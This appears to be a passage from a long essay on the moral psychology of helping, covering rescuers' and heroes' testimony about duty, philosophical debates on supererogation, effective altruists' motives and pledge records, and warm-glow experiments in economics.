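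*Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014) analysed what 51 winners of the Carnegie Medal had told journalists. The Carnegie Hero Fund gives the medal to civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks to save somebody's life, and excludes people who were responsible for the victim's safety. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 347 "extraordinary altruists" with 207 other adults. The altruists had donated an organ or bone marrow, done humanitarian aid work or won the Carnegie Medal, and 132 of them had given a kidney to a stranger.

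### Duty, speed, concern and satisfaction

All of Monroe's rescuers insisted there had been no choice to make. Durr said the same about her work for civil rights, and the Oliners' rescuers felt they owed help to other people in general. John Weidner helped Jews escape through the Dutch resistance, and the Gestapo beat him severely. When an interviewer asked whether he had done something extraordinarily good, he said no: "I did my duty. That is all." The philosopher Sasha Arridge observes in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* (2025) that rescuers seldom mention morality by name. But when asked why they had to help, they talk about compassion, other people's needs and a shared humanity, so it is fair to assume they mean a moral "must".

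Many of them also describe acting without thinking. Rand and Epstein took the part of each interview where the medal winner explained the decision, and paid 312 people online to rate such statements from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). The raters also rated 50 statements by other people, half about following an intuition and half about reasoning carefully. The medal winners' statements averaged 2.6, close to the 2.8 for the intuitive decisions and far from the 6.2 for the reasoned ones. Christine Marty, a student who rescued someone from a car in a flash flood, was thankful that she could "act and not think about it".

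Some emergencies leave no time to think, so Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to estimate how much time each rescuer had. In 36 of the 51 cases the estimate was at least a minute, and the statements from those cases still sounded intuitive. However, somebody watching a car fill with water may feel they have less time than they do.

Rescuers of Jews often had years to reconsider. Margot, whom Monroe interviewed, hid strangers and worked with the Dutch resistance for most of the war. The Gestapo arrested her six times, and she had an affair with one of its commanders to get information. Monroe pointed out that this must have taken a lot of planning, and kept asking how she had decided to do it. Margot answered, "Honey, I never even thought about it." She probably thought hard about how to protect people but never about whether to.

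Other altruists think about whether to act. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a 2026 paper about vegetarian children, counts giving a kidney to a stranger as a deliberate, calculated act, unlike saving somebody from drowning. The motives that extraordinary altruists describe to researchers range from religious faith to a utilitarian wish to do as much good as possible.

Concern for others is the most common theme across the studies. Otto Springer, who saved more than a hundred Jews, said he "came across many things that demanded my compassion". According to *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*, Monroe concluded that rescuers thought of themselves as part of all mankind more than as members of a family, nation or religion.

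Rhoads and colleagues looked for this concern in people's traits and choices instead of their explanations. Five of their six groups of altruists scored higher than the comparison group on honesty-humility, which people who exploit others for gain tend to lack. Four groups, including the kidney donors and the medal winners, scored lower on personal distress, the tendency to become upset for oneself in an emergency.

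A smaller sample of 275 people also imagined a list of the hundred people closest to them, in order, and said how much money they would give up for people at different places on it. Generosity usually falls with distance according to this formula:

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount a person would give up for somebody at place N on the list, V₀ is the amount she would give up if distance made no difference, and k measures how fast her generosity falls with distance. Among people who had given a kidney to a stranger, k was about a quarter of its value in the comparison group. If V₀ is $80 for two people, but k is 0.06 for one and 0.015 for the other, the first would give up about $11 for the hundredth person on the list and the second would give up $32. The medal winners did not differ clearly from the comparison group on this task, perhaps because so few of them took part.

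This wider concern does not seem to make altruists less loyal to those near them. According to *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, they put more weight than other people on preventing harm, but just as much on loyalty to their own group.

The finding about personal distress is relevant to case B because somebody less absorbed in her own discomfort could probably attend to the drunk man more easily. Helping would only have to bother her less, even if it didn't feel good.

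Archer notes in *Heroic Supererogation* that many of the rescuers the Oliners interviewed felt a strong inner satisfaction at having helped, and many said that they could not have forgiven themselves otherwise. But this satisfaction cannot have been a condition of their help, as it is for someone who helps only when it feels good. The Nazis sent Springer to a concentration camp for what he did, and anyone who hid people only while it felt good would have stopped at the first threat of discovery.

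Margot denied that she had helped people to avoid guilt, which would also have meant acting on a feeling. When Monroe mentioned that other rescuers could not have lived with themselves if they had refused, Margot replied that this had nothing to do with it. Even for the others, guilt is a weaker explanation than concern or duty, because people expect to feel guilty about turning someone away only if they already think they should let that person in.

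### Selection, memory and expected modesty

Heroes, rescuers and donors cannot tell us much about ordinary helpers, because researchers chose them for doing something remarkable. Some heroes are also missing because they died in the attempt, including 12 of the 94 people who received the Carnegie Medal in 2016, according to *Psychopathy to Altruism*. Rand and Epstein had no statements from people who saw somebody drowning and stayed on the bank. Some of those people may have decided just as quickly, so the medal winners' speed does not show that quick decisions make people more likely to help.

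Colby and Damon studied people who had dedicated their lives to a cause. Someone who made one large gift after a moving talk and then lost interest would not have qualified. Their book is therefore good evidence that devotion can survive bad moods, but it can't show how common gifts like the one in case C are.

The rescuers may also have misremembered. They spoke to interviewers long after the war, and a person who knows how the story ended can easily forget that she hesitated. But this doesn't explain every case. Raoul Wallenberg, who saved Jews in Hungary, also said he had no choice, and that he would "never be able to go back to Stockholm" unless he had done everything a man could do. He spoke in the present tense, apparently while still in danger.

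People may also say what they think a hero should say. A woman who told a reporter that she had done far more than morality required would sound boastful, so "I only did what I had to" may sometimes be a polite formula, like telling a grateful guest that dinner was no trouble. Rhoads and colleagues partly answer this worry. They asked about 400 other American adults to guess what traits such altruists would have, and the guesses did not match the traits that set the altruists apart. If the altruists had been playing the part that the public expects, the two lists should have been similar. But the traits came mostly from questionnaires in which people described themselves, and the altruists did so after the acts that made them unusual.

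### The heroism paradox

Onlookers call many of these acts optional, while the people who performed them say they had to act. Some of this disagreement is only apparent. *Rare and Costly Prosocial Behaviors Are Perceived as Heroic* reports three studies, with 408 participants in all, in which people judged an act heroic when it was rare and required great sacrifice, however strongly they thought people ought to do it. So when a neighbour calls a rescuer a hero and the rescuer says she only did her duty, both may be right. Wesley Autrey, who saved a stranger on the New York subway, said "I did what I felt was right", which a person could say about a duty or about an act she thought was optional.

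Other statements leave less room for doubt. In April 1945, Daniel Inouye, an American lieutenant, attacked a ridge in Italy that three machine guns were defending. He destroyed one position with grenades and silenced another, although a sniper had wounded him, and he went on directing his platoon after an explosion shattered his right arm. Sixty-five years later he explained that "I had my job, my obligation and my mission to accomplish". Archer and Ridge (2015), in *The Heroism Paradox*, think that he was mistaken and that he went beyond his duty. To assess his mistake, they imagine Wise Inouye, who does the same things but knows that he could permissibly have left the battlefield. They then make four plausible claims:

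1. Wise Inouye is not a more virtuous person overall than the real Inouye.
2. Wise Inouye has more moral wisdom, and moral wisdom is a virtue.
3. The two men do not differ in any other virtue or vice.
4. If two people differ only in that one has more of some virtue, that person is more virtuous overall.

The last three claims imply that Wise Inouye is the better man, which contradicts the first.

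Archer and Ridge argue that knowing when an act is optional is a virtue, even though this knowledge might make people less likely to do the act. They say that people who see duties everywhere tend to lecture others and resent them unfairly. They quote Kant's description of a "fantastically virtuous" man who covers his path with duties like man-traps and cares whether his neighbour eats meat or fish.

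Archer and Ridge use Colby and Damon's study to argue that Inouye and Wise Inouye differ in more than Inouye's mistake about his duty. Colby and Damon found that their exemplars did not see themselves as sacrificing their own interests to morality, because their personal and moral goals had gradually grown together. In a 2011 study, Jeremy Frimer and colleagues also found that exemplars had joined the two more closely than a comparison group had. Archer and Ridge call this "moral depth" and count it as a virtue. They think it also explains Inouye's mistake. He cared so much about his platoon's success that he did not notice how much he was giving up, so he took an optional act for a duty. If Wise Inouye does notice, he probably identifies less with his platoon and so has somewhat less moral depth.

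This account fits the exemplars well, but it implies that depth and clear sight are harder to combine than they seem to be. A mother who gives her daughter a kidney can know exactly what she is losing and love the girl no less. If Wise Inouye were like her, he would have the real Inouye's devotion and more wisdom, and it would be natural to call him the better man after all. Inouye is also an awkward example because he was an officer in battle, and part of the "obligation" he mentioned was ordinary military duty. Weidner, a civilian volunteer, would have been a better example.

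### Modesty, mistake or personal necessity

Urmson thought that heroes who say they only did their duty are being modest. Arridge objects that a modest person keeps quiet about her achievements but does not lie about them, and that it would be odd if the people we most admire regularly lied in serious interviews. Archer and Ridge add that Wise Inouye could be perfectly modest without boasting, admitting that he had gone beyond duty only when an interviewer pressed him. A polite formula is not quite a lie, so modesty may still explain some brief remarks to reporters. It does not explain why Margot gave Monroe the same answer each time Monroe returned to the question.

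Colby and Damon were struck by how certain their exemplars were. This counts against another suggestion, that heroes are unsure what duty requires and assume it is demanding to be on the safe side.

Heroes who are sincere and certain may still be mistaken, as Archer and Ridge believe. Arridge finds this hard to accept if virtue is a kind of expertise, as Annas thinks, because experts should not be ignorant of basic facts in their own field. Archer and Ridge reasonably answer that a good trait can make a particular mistake more likely. Loyalty, for instance, can blind people to their friends' faults.

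Some philosophers conclude that heroes are right to say they only did their duty, and that onlookers are wrong to think they did more. Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay argue that heroes have well-developed moral judgement, so they are more likely to know what duty requires. Vanessa Carbonell adds that heroes know what their sacrifices are like, so their testimony gives us some reason to think that duty requires more of everyone. But heroes seldom blame people who did less, which makes this conclusion harder to accept.

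Archer also describes an explanation in which nobody is wrong. Bernard Williams noticed that people sometimes say "I can't" about something they are physically able to do, because doing it would go against everything they care about. He called this "moral incapacity". Wallenberg's remark about Stockholm sounds like this, and so do the Oliners' rescuers who said they could not stand by. A man can find it impossible to leave and still not think that everyone in his position has a duty to stay. This reading fits "I had no choice" but not "I did my duty", so Wallenberg and Weidner may need different explanations.

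Weigel (2023), in *Supererogatory Duties and Caregiver Heroic Testimony*, argues that when caregivers deny being heroes, they can also be protesting. She discusses nurses early in the Covid pandemic and people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. Their sacrifices are enormous, but nearly everyone agrees that caring for these patients is their duty, and many of them resent being called heroes. "I don't need a compliment; I need safe staffing," one nurse said. Weigel's explanation is that praise for heroes distracts attention from the conditions that make an ordinary duty so demanding. This is convincing about the nurse but less so about some family carers, such as the woman who had looked after her disabled husband for 29 years and attributed it to being a Lancashire lass, since "all Lancashire people are like that".

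### Arridge's claim that better people owe more

Arridge (2025) argues in *Morality Demands More Of You The Better You Are* that a rescuer can be right that she had to help, while her neighbours are right that they did not have to.

1. An act that morality would otherwise require is optional if the person's self-interested reasons against it are strong enough. This is the usual explanation of why dangerous rescues are optional.
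2. How strong a self-interested reason is depends partly on how much the person cares about what is at stake. For example, a climber who stops caring about mountains has less reason to go on holiday to Snowdonia.
3. Selfless people care less about their own good when there are strong moral reasons to give it up, and selflessness is a virtue.
4. So a selfless person has weaker reasons against making a sacrifice, and morality may require it of her when it would be optional for somebody more selfish.

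Arridge illustrates the third step with two people who pass a homeless man on their way to buy a snack. They are equally hungry, but one thinks her snack matters less now that she has seen him. Portmore's scores for case C show how the conclusion follows. If the woman in that case cared less about what her money would buy, keeping it might score 7 instead of 10. That is below the 8 for giving, so she would have to give.

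Arridge accepts that Springer would have deserved blame if he had given up his rescues, while a more selfish man would not. To make this easier to accept, he adds that hardly anyone could have blamed Springer without hypocrisy. He also denies that people can escape every duty by caring intensely about themselves. Caring strengthens a reason as an amplifier strengthens a sound, but only up to a limit. He does not say what the limit is, so we can't tell whether the feeling-dependent helper's love of her free evenings excuses her in case D.

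Arridge's theory excuses people because of a trait that we criticise in them, which is the consequence that made Archer doubt that people owe more when they enjoy helping. Arridge replies that selfish people still deserve a low opinion even when they do nothing wrong. He also recognises that many societies teach women to put their own interests last, so on his view women will often have heavier duties than men. He calls this a form of exploitation and blames the society, not his theory. But his theory implies that a daughter whose family has trained her to neglect herself may do wrong by refusing to nurse her father, while her spoiled brother does no wrong by refusing. Most people would say that the brother owes at least as much, and that the daughter has been made to feel a heavier duty than she has.

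The theory also fits the views of heroes and onlookers less fully than it is meant to. Onlookers usually think Weidner's work was optional for Weidner, not just that it would have been optional for them. Arridge has to say they are wrong about him because they cannot imagine being so selfless. One of Monroe's rescuers said, "What I did is what everybody normally should be doing." Arridge may be right that this expresses an ideal, but he is then reinterpreting the testimony he set out to respect.

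### Whether it is better not to think

Arridge's thesis also contains an argument that Margot's way of acting deserves more credit than a careful decision would. He compares moral action with driving. A good driver responds to the road without thinking, and stops to work things out only at an unfamiliar junction. People deliberate only when they are unsure, and someone with complete mastery would never be unsure. So the best actions are those that respond immediately to the reasons that make them right.

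Arridge tests this with an invented counterpart of Margot, called Shmargot, who does everything Margot did, but only after weighing the risks each time. He thinks Shmargot is a hero whose acts deserve slightly less credit than Margot's. He also adapts Williams's example of the drowning wife. Bryony dives in at once to save her partner instead of a stranger, while Aled first lists the arguments for and against saving his. Arridge grants that a careful decision can have its own merit, because it shows a commitment to doing right when one could have done otherwise, but he thinks Bryony's act is better overall.

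Many people will agree about Aled, but Margot's situation was different. Hiding strangers endangered her children, and stopping to consider that might have shown proper concern for them. Arridge answers that a person can feel torn without being unsure, and that we should trust Margot's testimony over the intuitions of philosophers who have never faced such a choice. But by that standard we should also listen to altruists who do deliberate, such as people who give a kidney to a stranger after long thought. Margot's testimony shows that a person can do great good without deliberating, but not that deliberating would have made her acts any less good.

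Arridge's argument does not help someone who does good only when she feels like it. She carries her neighbour's shopping without a second thought, but she walks past the drunk man just as spontaneously. Acting quickly earns a person more credit only if she is responding to somebody's need, and a woman who hesitates and then calls the ambulance does better than one who leaves at once. Arridge agrees that people who are not yet experts should stop and think.

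### Whether judging an act good is enough to move us

If Weidner had thought that his work for the resistance was good but optional, he might not have done it. Philosophers disagree about *motivational internalism*, the view that moral judgements by their very nature motivate people, at least to some degree. Its supporters point out how strange it would be for someone to judge that eating meat is wrong but feel no inclination at all to stop. In *Motivational Judgement Internalism and The Problem of Supererogation*, Archer asks whether the view also holds for acts that people judge good but not required.

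Archer argues that someone can judge an act to be good, or beyond the call of duty, without feeling motivated to do it. Nobody is puzzled if Judy says that giving away all her spare income would go beyond the call of duty but feels no wish to do it. Archer reports that while writing his article, he judged that it would be good to help at a soup kitchen but felt no motivation to go.

Internalists often reply to counterexamples by limiting their claim to people who are rational, virtuous or normal. Archer thinks that none of these limits helps here. A person can rationally be unmoved by an act that they may reasonably leave undone, and Weidner could have worked six days a week for the resistance without feeling any pull to work a seventh. Archer imagines Planet Duty to show that a whole community could be like Judy. People there always feel moved to do what they think they must, and they applaud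 anyone who does more, but nobody ever feels moved to do more. He finds this world conceivable, whereas people who felt no pull towards any of their duties would hardly seem to have a morality.

He concludes that internalists should claim a necessary link with motivation only for judgements about what is required. They then need to explain why those judgements are special. One explanation is that a person always has most reason to do what morality requires, and that a rational person feels moved to do what she thinks she has most reason to do. But this is controversial, and Dorsey, for example, thinks a person can reasonably decline to do her moral duty.

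Archer concludes only that a sincere person can judge an act good and optional and feel no wish to do it. His soup kitchen example is weaker than it looks, because a faint wish to go is easy to miss when a person has work to finish. He also does not show that such judgements never move people. In Horgan and Timmons's example, Olivia invites her neighbour to a baseball game just because it would be a nice thing to do.

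If that is right, people who think a sacrifice is optional often need something besides that judgement to make it. For the woman in case C, that was elation. Weidner thought his work was a duty, and Margot never considered the alternative, so neither had to wait for such a feeling.

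## What committed givers say about duty, opportunity and guilt

Weidner and Margot helped people who might have died without them, during a war that eventually ended. Someone who gives away part of her salary every year until she retires needs a motive that lasts through decades of ordinary life. Members of *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, have argued for years about what that motive should be. They often start from Singer's claim that people in rich countries must help distant strangers, just as they must help a drowning child.

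### Obligation and opportunity

In *Are you motivated by obligation, or opportunity?* (2017), Julia Galef divides people who want to improve the world into two camps, using names from a post by Luke Muehlhauser. The obligation camp agrees with Singer that helping strangers is a duty. The opportunity camp denies this, but enjoys helping and looks for promising chances to do it.

Holden Karnofsky sees doing good as an opportunity. He left finance to start the charity evaluator GiveWell with a colleague, and in GiveWell's *Excited altruism* (2013) he denies that the move was a sacrifice. He finds the work more interesting than finance, and the pay cut has hardly changed how he lives. He compares his interest in doing good to other people's interest in sport, stamps or religion. But he gets excited about a problem only if it is important and few people are working on it, and he would lose interest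 in a cause if he thought he could do more good elsewhere.

Karnofsky's feelings depend on how much good he can do, which makes him a better helper than the woman in our four cases, whose feelings depend on whether a neighbour is cheerful or a doctor speaks well. Still, one reader asked what he would do if he woke up with a passion for working in a soup kitchen and little passion for GiveWell. Karnofsky found this hard to imagine, but said there was "a real chance" that he would choose the soup kitchen. In a 2015 book quoted in EA Forum's *Excited vs. obligatory altruism*, Singer asks why Karnofsky would find this a tough decision, since he would just go if passion were all that mattered to him. Singer concludes that reason also plays a part in Karnofsky's choices.

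Karnofsky's own comparison with sport supports Singer. A basketball player may be in pain and want to go home and watch television, but she plays on and is proud of it afterwards. Someone who helps only when it feels good is like a player who leaves the game when it starts to hurt.

Galef's objection to the opportunity camp is that people do many useful things mainly because they feel they have to. Few of us find it exciting to queue, pick up our litter or do our share of the chores. Waiting with the drunk man in case B is a similar task. But she also says that a constant feeling of obligation can make people anxious or burn them out, so that they help less. She has the impression that thoughtful groups tend to move from obligation towards opportunity over time. That may be because they learn what works, or because the people who felt most burdened have left.

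### The bomb under Tokyo

In *Altruistic Motivations* (2015), Nate Soares rejects both the duty view and the opportunity view. He agrees that guilt and shame are poor motivators, but he finds talk of exciting opportunities disturbing. In his example, a stranger brings you the "great news" that a mad scientist has planted a bomb that will destroy Tokyo, and that you can disarm it by sending the scientist $500. Nobody would call this a wonderful opportunity. Soares likewise thinks that if a few thousand dollars can save a life, something has gone horribly wrong with the world.

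He is right that the word "opportunity" can draw attention to the donor and away from the person in danger. But people can be excited that they can help and still wish that nobody needed it, just as a firefighter can be thrilled to carry a child out of a burning house without being glad about the fire.

Soares advises readers to drop their obligations and do what they want. They may then discover that living only for themselves feels hollow, or that they care about other people, and he invites those who do to join in. He denies that any outside authority decides what is right. This advice could suit a guilty, overworked donor who already cares about others, but it is little use to the feeling-dependent helper, who already does what she feels like doing. She might discover that she wanted the drunk man to live more than she wanted to get home. If not, Soares would have no ground for telling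 her to stay. One reader objected that, by his principle, sadists should also do what they want.

### Whether giving is required and what keeps people giving

The same reader thought that Soares had treated two questions as one: whether guilt is a good motivator and whether we have duties to others. We may have such duties even if guilt is a bad motivator. People who say that we ought to help usually say so because they think it is true, not because they think it is useful to believe. Galef is right that which attitude does the most good is an empirical question, but the answer would not show whether a rich person who gives nothing does wrong.

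A person can therefore think that giving is required and still be moved by excitement, as the EA Forum's article points out. A father has a duty to feed his children, but he may cook for them because he loves cooking. Conversely, according to the article, Brian Tomasik finds the sense of duty deeply motivating, although he thinks that people ultimately have no reason to help others apart from their own inclinations. So Karnofsky could be right about what motivates him, and Singer could be right that Karnofsky has a duty to do good. If Karnofsky also accepted the duty, it could stay in the background, as Baron's secondary motive does, and take over when he was bored.

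*Moral Obligation and Moral Opportunity*, a later forum post, describes the choice between the two attitudes as a choice of where to put zero on a scale of moral scores. Most people would rank a devoted altruist above someone who mostly sits on the couch and looks after her plants, and would rank the gardener far above a serial killer. Adding the same number to all three scores keeps this order but changes how people feel. If the altruist scores zero, the gardener's score is negative and she feels guilty. If the gardener scores zero, she feels fine, and the altruist can be proud of doing more. The post recommends giving the gardener the zero because this is better for people's emotional health, though it acknowledges that its only evidence is anecdotal.

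One commenter replied that most people in these circles are utilitarians, who have no room for acts that are good but not required, so "moral opportunities" are just obligations with a nicer name. The commenter added that newcomers will notice if a community admires only those who take every opportunity. The post is right that a ranking doesn't tell us where wrongdoing begins, but neither does comfort. If we put the zero at walking past the drunk man, the helper in case B would feel fine. The post rejects putting it at the serial killer, and so relies on some judgement about what people owe one another.

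Joe Carlsmith (2020), on his blog Hands and Cities, describes another problem with thinking in terms of duty. He imagines setting out on an autumn walk that he has looked forward to all week. He notices a commotion by a distant river but goes on, because the light is fading. Later he learns that a man drowned there, trapped under machinery that his wife, his son and three other people could not lift. One more person might have saved him. Carlsmith thinks he would feel regret more than guilt, because he would gladly give up the walk for the man's life. But someone who thinks of morality as a kind of tax would be relieved not to have seen the river clearly, because seeing it would have obliged him to give up his walk. Benn made a similar prediction about people who think they must always do what is best.

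Several readers doubted that this makes morality less demanding. One pointed out that the walker did not know what was happening, whereas people who have heard Singer's argument do. Another asked what would happen if somebody were drowning on every walk, and thought she would gradually get used to it. Regret may therefore be a better motive than guilt for a single rescue, but that doesn't settle how many walks we should give up when someone always needs rescuing.

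### Buying good feelings and good results separately

People who rely on excitement will be drawn to the gifts that feel best. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that they get that feeling separately, for less money. He calls the pleasure of helping "warm fuzzies" and units of good done "utilons", and thinks a gift meant to provide both usually provides little of either. A donor who writes a $10 million cheque to a breast-cancer charity will probably feel less joy than someone who sees one person's life turn around, and other charities could do much more good with the money. Yudkowsky would advise a new billionaire to spend at least twenty times as much on results as on fuzzies. People with less money can get their fuzzies by volunteering at a soup kitchen or holding doors open.

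He does such things himself to keep up his willpower. On a walk, he once saw a parked car with its boot open and rang the owner's doorbell. He calls this a "selfish good deed" and was surprised that thinking of it that way didn't spoil the feeling. He suspects that his altruism would fade if he got used to walking past problems, though he has not tested this. He warns that other people may be different.

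The woman in case C got her elation and her results from the same donation. Suppose, as before, that three months' pay would treat twenty children at the doctor's clinic or forty at the clinic with the dull annual report. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she could give one twenty-first of the money to the doctor and the rest to the other clinic. The money would then treat about 39 children, and she might still feel most of the elation.

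But the feeling-dependent helper won't follow this rule, because sending the larger sum gives her no pleasure. Yudkowsky's advice is for people who already want good results and use pleasant acts to keep themselves going. It could even backfire with someone who is only partly like her, who may give less if small kindnesses make them feel they have done their bit.

### What surveys and pledge records show

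In an informal Facebook poll in 2015, 57 per cent of 68 effective altruists saw the movement mainly as an obligation and 43 per cent mainly as an opportunity. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were just the people who saw the poll and chose to answer, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

Larger surveys gave similar results. .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* had answers from 2,352 people who considered themselves effective altruists. The philosopher Amy Berg (2023), in *Why Ten Percent?*, reports that 34 per cent of them saw the movement only as an opportunity, while 63 per cent saw it as an obligation or as both. In the 2017 survey, with 1,837 responses, over 56 per cent chose "moral duty" or "obligation". But "moral duty" was a new option that replaced "both", according to Gertsch (2017)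 in *EA Survey 2017 Series*. About as many people chose it as had chosen "both" in 2015, and fewer chose "obligation". Some readers saw no difference between the two terms, while others thought "obligation" sounded like something forced on them. Neither survey used a random sample, and answers could reflect either what people believe or what motivates them.

Giving What We Can's *Member motivations survey* (2021) measured motives more directly. In it, 124 people who had pledged to give away at least a tenth of their income rated 25 statements and picked the three that motivated them most. Almost half picked the statement that their luck in being born in a rich country gave them a responsibility to help, nearly twice as many as picked the version that called helping an opportunity. However, the opportunity version had the higher average rating, because a few members rated the responsibility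 version very low. The third most popular choice was that the pledge gave their lives meaning or purpose.

There is less evidence about guilt and burnout. In the 2015 survey, 37 per cent of those who answered said worries about not being "EA enough" sometimes kept them from acting or taking part. This suggests that high standards can discourage people, as Benn predicted. But only about half of respondents answered this question, which was not about burnout as such, and people who had already given up on the movement were unlikely to take the survey.

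Pledge records show how long people keep giving. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated the percentage of pledgers who record a gift t years after their first year:

P(t) = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52ᵗ

The figure is 59 per cent in the first year, 44 per cent a year later and 29 per cent after five years, and it hardly falls after that. Those who keep recording gifts give about $8,500 a year on average.

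People who record no gifts may still be giving, since the pledge doesn't require them to report. When *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* charted earlier figures, several readers replied that they kept their pledge without recording their gifts, one of them for ten years. But Whitfield's surveys of people who had stopped recording found little sign that most of them still gave, and he raised the recorded total by only 14 per cent to allow for missing gifts. Some automatic records may also continue after the donor has stopped giving. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had thought, though those who stay give more over time.

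People who took a smaller trial pledge first were much more likely to keep the full one. Aristotle would say that practice had made them more generous, but it is also likely that people who disliked the trial never took the full pledge. The survey of members cannot show whether those moved by responsibility keep their pledges longer than those moved by opportunity, because members answered it only once.

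A pledge can, however, make people less dependent on their moods. Members gave high ratings to the statements that pledging helped them live by their own values and would keep them accountable. If the woman in case C had made a pledge while elated, she would have had a reason to give in later years, when no talk had moved her. Berg notes that people have some obligation to keep such a promise, even if they had no duty to make it, but the records suggest that many still stop giving.

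### Strict about where, relaxed about how much

Berg finds a tension in effective altruists' standards. They insist that donations should go where they do the most good, but commonly ask people to give only a tenth of their income. William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, admits that the figure is arbitrary, but defends it as a round number that is manageable and well above what most people would otherwise give.

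MacAskill also describes effective altruism as a project that people may take up if they like, rather than a set of claims about duty. Berg replies that this can't explain why anyone should give a tenth. People may do pottery as a career or twice a year, and if giving is optional in the same way, they may give 1 per cent. Berg adds that MacAskill's view makes it hard to criticise people outside the movement, as Singer did when David Geffen gave millions to the Lincoln Center, a performing arts complex in New York, because nobody does wrong by declining to join someone else's project. This second objection is a little too quick, since we can tell someone that he should have given to a better cause without saying that he did wrong. But Berg thinks that Singer was accusing Geffen of doing wrong.

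Another defence is that a higher figure would put people off. The philosopher Ben Sachs argues instead that a higher standard would bring in more money, because most people fall only slightly short of whatever standard they accept. He relies mainly on an experiment in which people cheated a little on a test for small sums. As Berg says, we can learn little from this about a lifelong commitment. Early on, more people seemed willing to pledge when Giving What We Can presented giving as an opportunity, but the evidence was anecdotal.

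Large demands may also alienate people from what they care about. Berg answers that strict rules about where to give can also alienate them. A mother whose child has had cancer might find it easier to give 20 per cent of her income to research on childhood cancer than 10 per cent to fighting a parasitic disease abroad. If her feelings are a reason to ask her for less money, they also seem to be a reason to let her choose the charity.

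Berg concludes that effective altruists should either be less strict about where people give or ask them to give more. Being less strict would mean giving up the comparison of charities that defines the movement, so she thinks they should ask for more. Effective altruists could reply that a tenth is just a convenient minimum for joining. That would explain the round number, but they would be conceding that members may owe more.

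Theron Pummer offers a compromise, which Berg calls "big altruism". A donor may sometimes choose a less effective charity, for instance because of a personal connection, if she gives enough extra to do the same amount of good. Berg objects that an arts charity might do less than a tenth as much good as the best health charities for the same money, so a donor who owed a tenth of her income would have to give the arts more than she earned. The compromise would be easier for the woman in case C to follow. If one moving talk counts as a personal connection, which is doubtful, she could give to the doctor's clinic, but she would have to give six months' pay to match the good three months' pay would do at the other clinic.

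## Experiments on the good feeling that helping gives

When Yudkowsky advised donors to buy their warm fuzzies separately, he assumed that giving produces both a result for other people and a feeling for the donor. In 1989 the economist James Andreoni proposed a formal model with the same assumption, in which donors care about what a charity achieves and also enjoy the act of giving. He called this enjoyment *warm glow*. Only the giver feels it, and it doesn't depend on what the gift achieves.

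His idea helped explain a puzzle about taxes. If donors cared only about how much a charity received, they would give a dollar less for every dollar that the government took from them and passed on to the charity. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, cites estimates that a dollar of government money displaces only between 5 and 28 cents of private giving.

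### A tax of ten

In Andreoni's model, how well off a person is by her own lights, which economists call her *utility*, depends on three amounts. They are what she spends on herself (x), the total that the charity receives (G) and her own gift (g). Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use this version:

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

α is the weight she puts on the charity's total, and β is the weight she puts on the act of giving itself. The logarithms (ln) mean that an extra pound matters less the more there already is.

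In a simple example, three donors each have 100 to spend. Each supports a different clinic, which gets another 20 from other people. At first each donor gives 40, so every clinic receives 60. Then the government taxes each donor 10 and gives the money to her clinic.

| Donor | α | β | Gift before | Gift after | Clinic's total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the clinic's total | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
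| Cares about the total and her own gift | 0.25 | 0.2 | 40 | 34 | 64 |
| Cares only about her own gift | 0 | 0.4 | 40 | 36 | 66 |

Economists call the donor in the top row a *pure altruist*. She gives exactly 10 less because that restores the amounts she wanted, 60 for the clinic and 60 for herself. The donor in the bottom row always gives 40 per cent of what she has, which is 90 after the tax. The donor in the middle row, an *impure altruist*, is glad that the clinic has more, but a gift of 30 would give her less warm glow than she wants. She cuts her gift by only 6, or about 60 per cent of the tax.

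Despite its name, β covers anything that makes a person's own gift matter to her apart from the result, not only pleasure. Ottoni-Wilhelm and co-authors mention a donor who feels guilty unless she gives a certain share of her income. Someone who gives a tenth of her income every year because she has pledged to would look the same in the data as someone who gives a tenth because she enjoys it.

### Tokens and children's books

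Andreoni tested the model on 108 economics students, in three-player games where each player had seven tokens. A table listed the earnings from every combination of contributions to a common fund. If all three players contributed three tokens, each earned 61 cents, and none of them could earn more by changing only her own contribution. If all contributed six, each earned 109 cents, but any of them could have earned more by contributing less. In some of the games, Andreoni took two tokens from every player as a tax and put them in the fund.

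Players who cared only about the payoffs should have cut their voluntary contributions by two tokens, the full amount of the tax. On average they cut them by 1.43 tokens, so the tax displaced voluntary giving equal to 71.5 per cent of its value. In the last round that each group played together, the figure was 84 per cent. Andreoni took the incomplete displacement as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing, even when the only beneficiaries are two anonymous students.

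A single displacement percentage isn't enough to determine how strong that benefit is. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues calculate that displacement of 80 per cent could come from a donor who cares far more about results than about giving, or from one who cares only about giving. Displacement also depends on how experimenters describe a tax, and in one study that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues cite, it was either zero or complete.

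They therefore measured it twice, with a more moving cause. Each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh could give money to buy books for a particular child whose home had just burned. A foundation contributed a fixed sum, and nobody else was giving the child books. Each student made six decisions, and the researchers carried out one chosen at random.

When the foundation's share rose from $4 to $10 and each student's own money fell by the same $6, students cut their gifts by 97 per cent of that amount. When the share rose from $28 to $34, they cut them by 82 per cent. An impure altruist would behave like this. Another book matters less to a child who already has plenty, so the wish to give becomes a larger part of the reason for giving. The evidence that students cut their gifts by less at the higher level is only moderately strong (p = 0.07).

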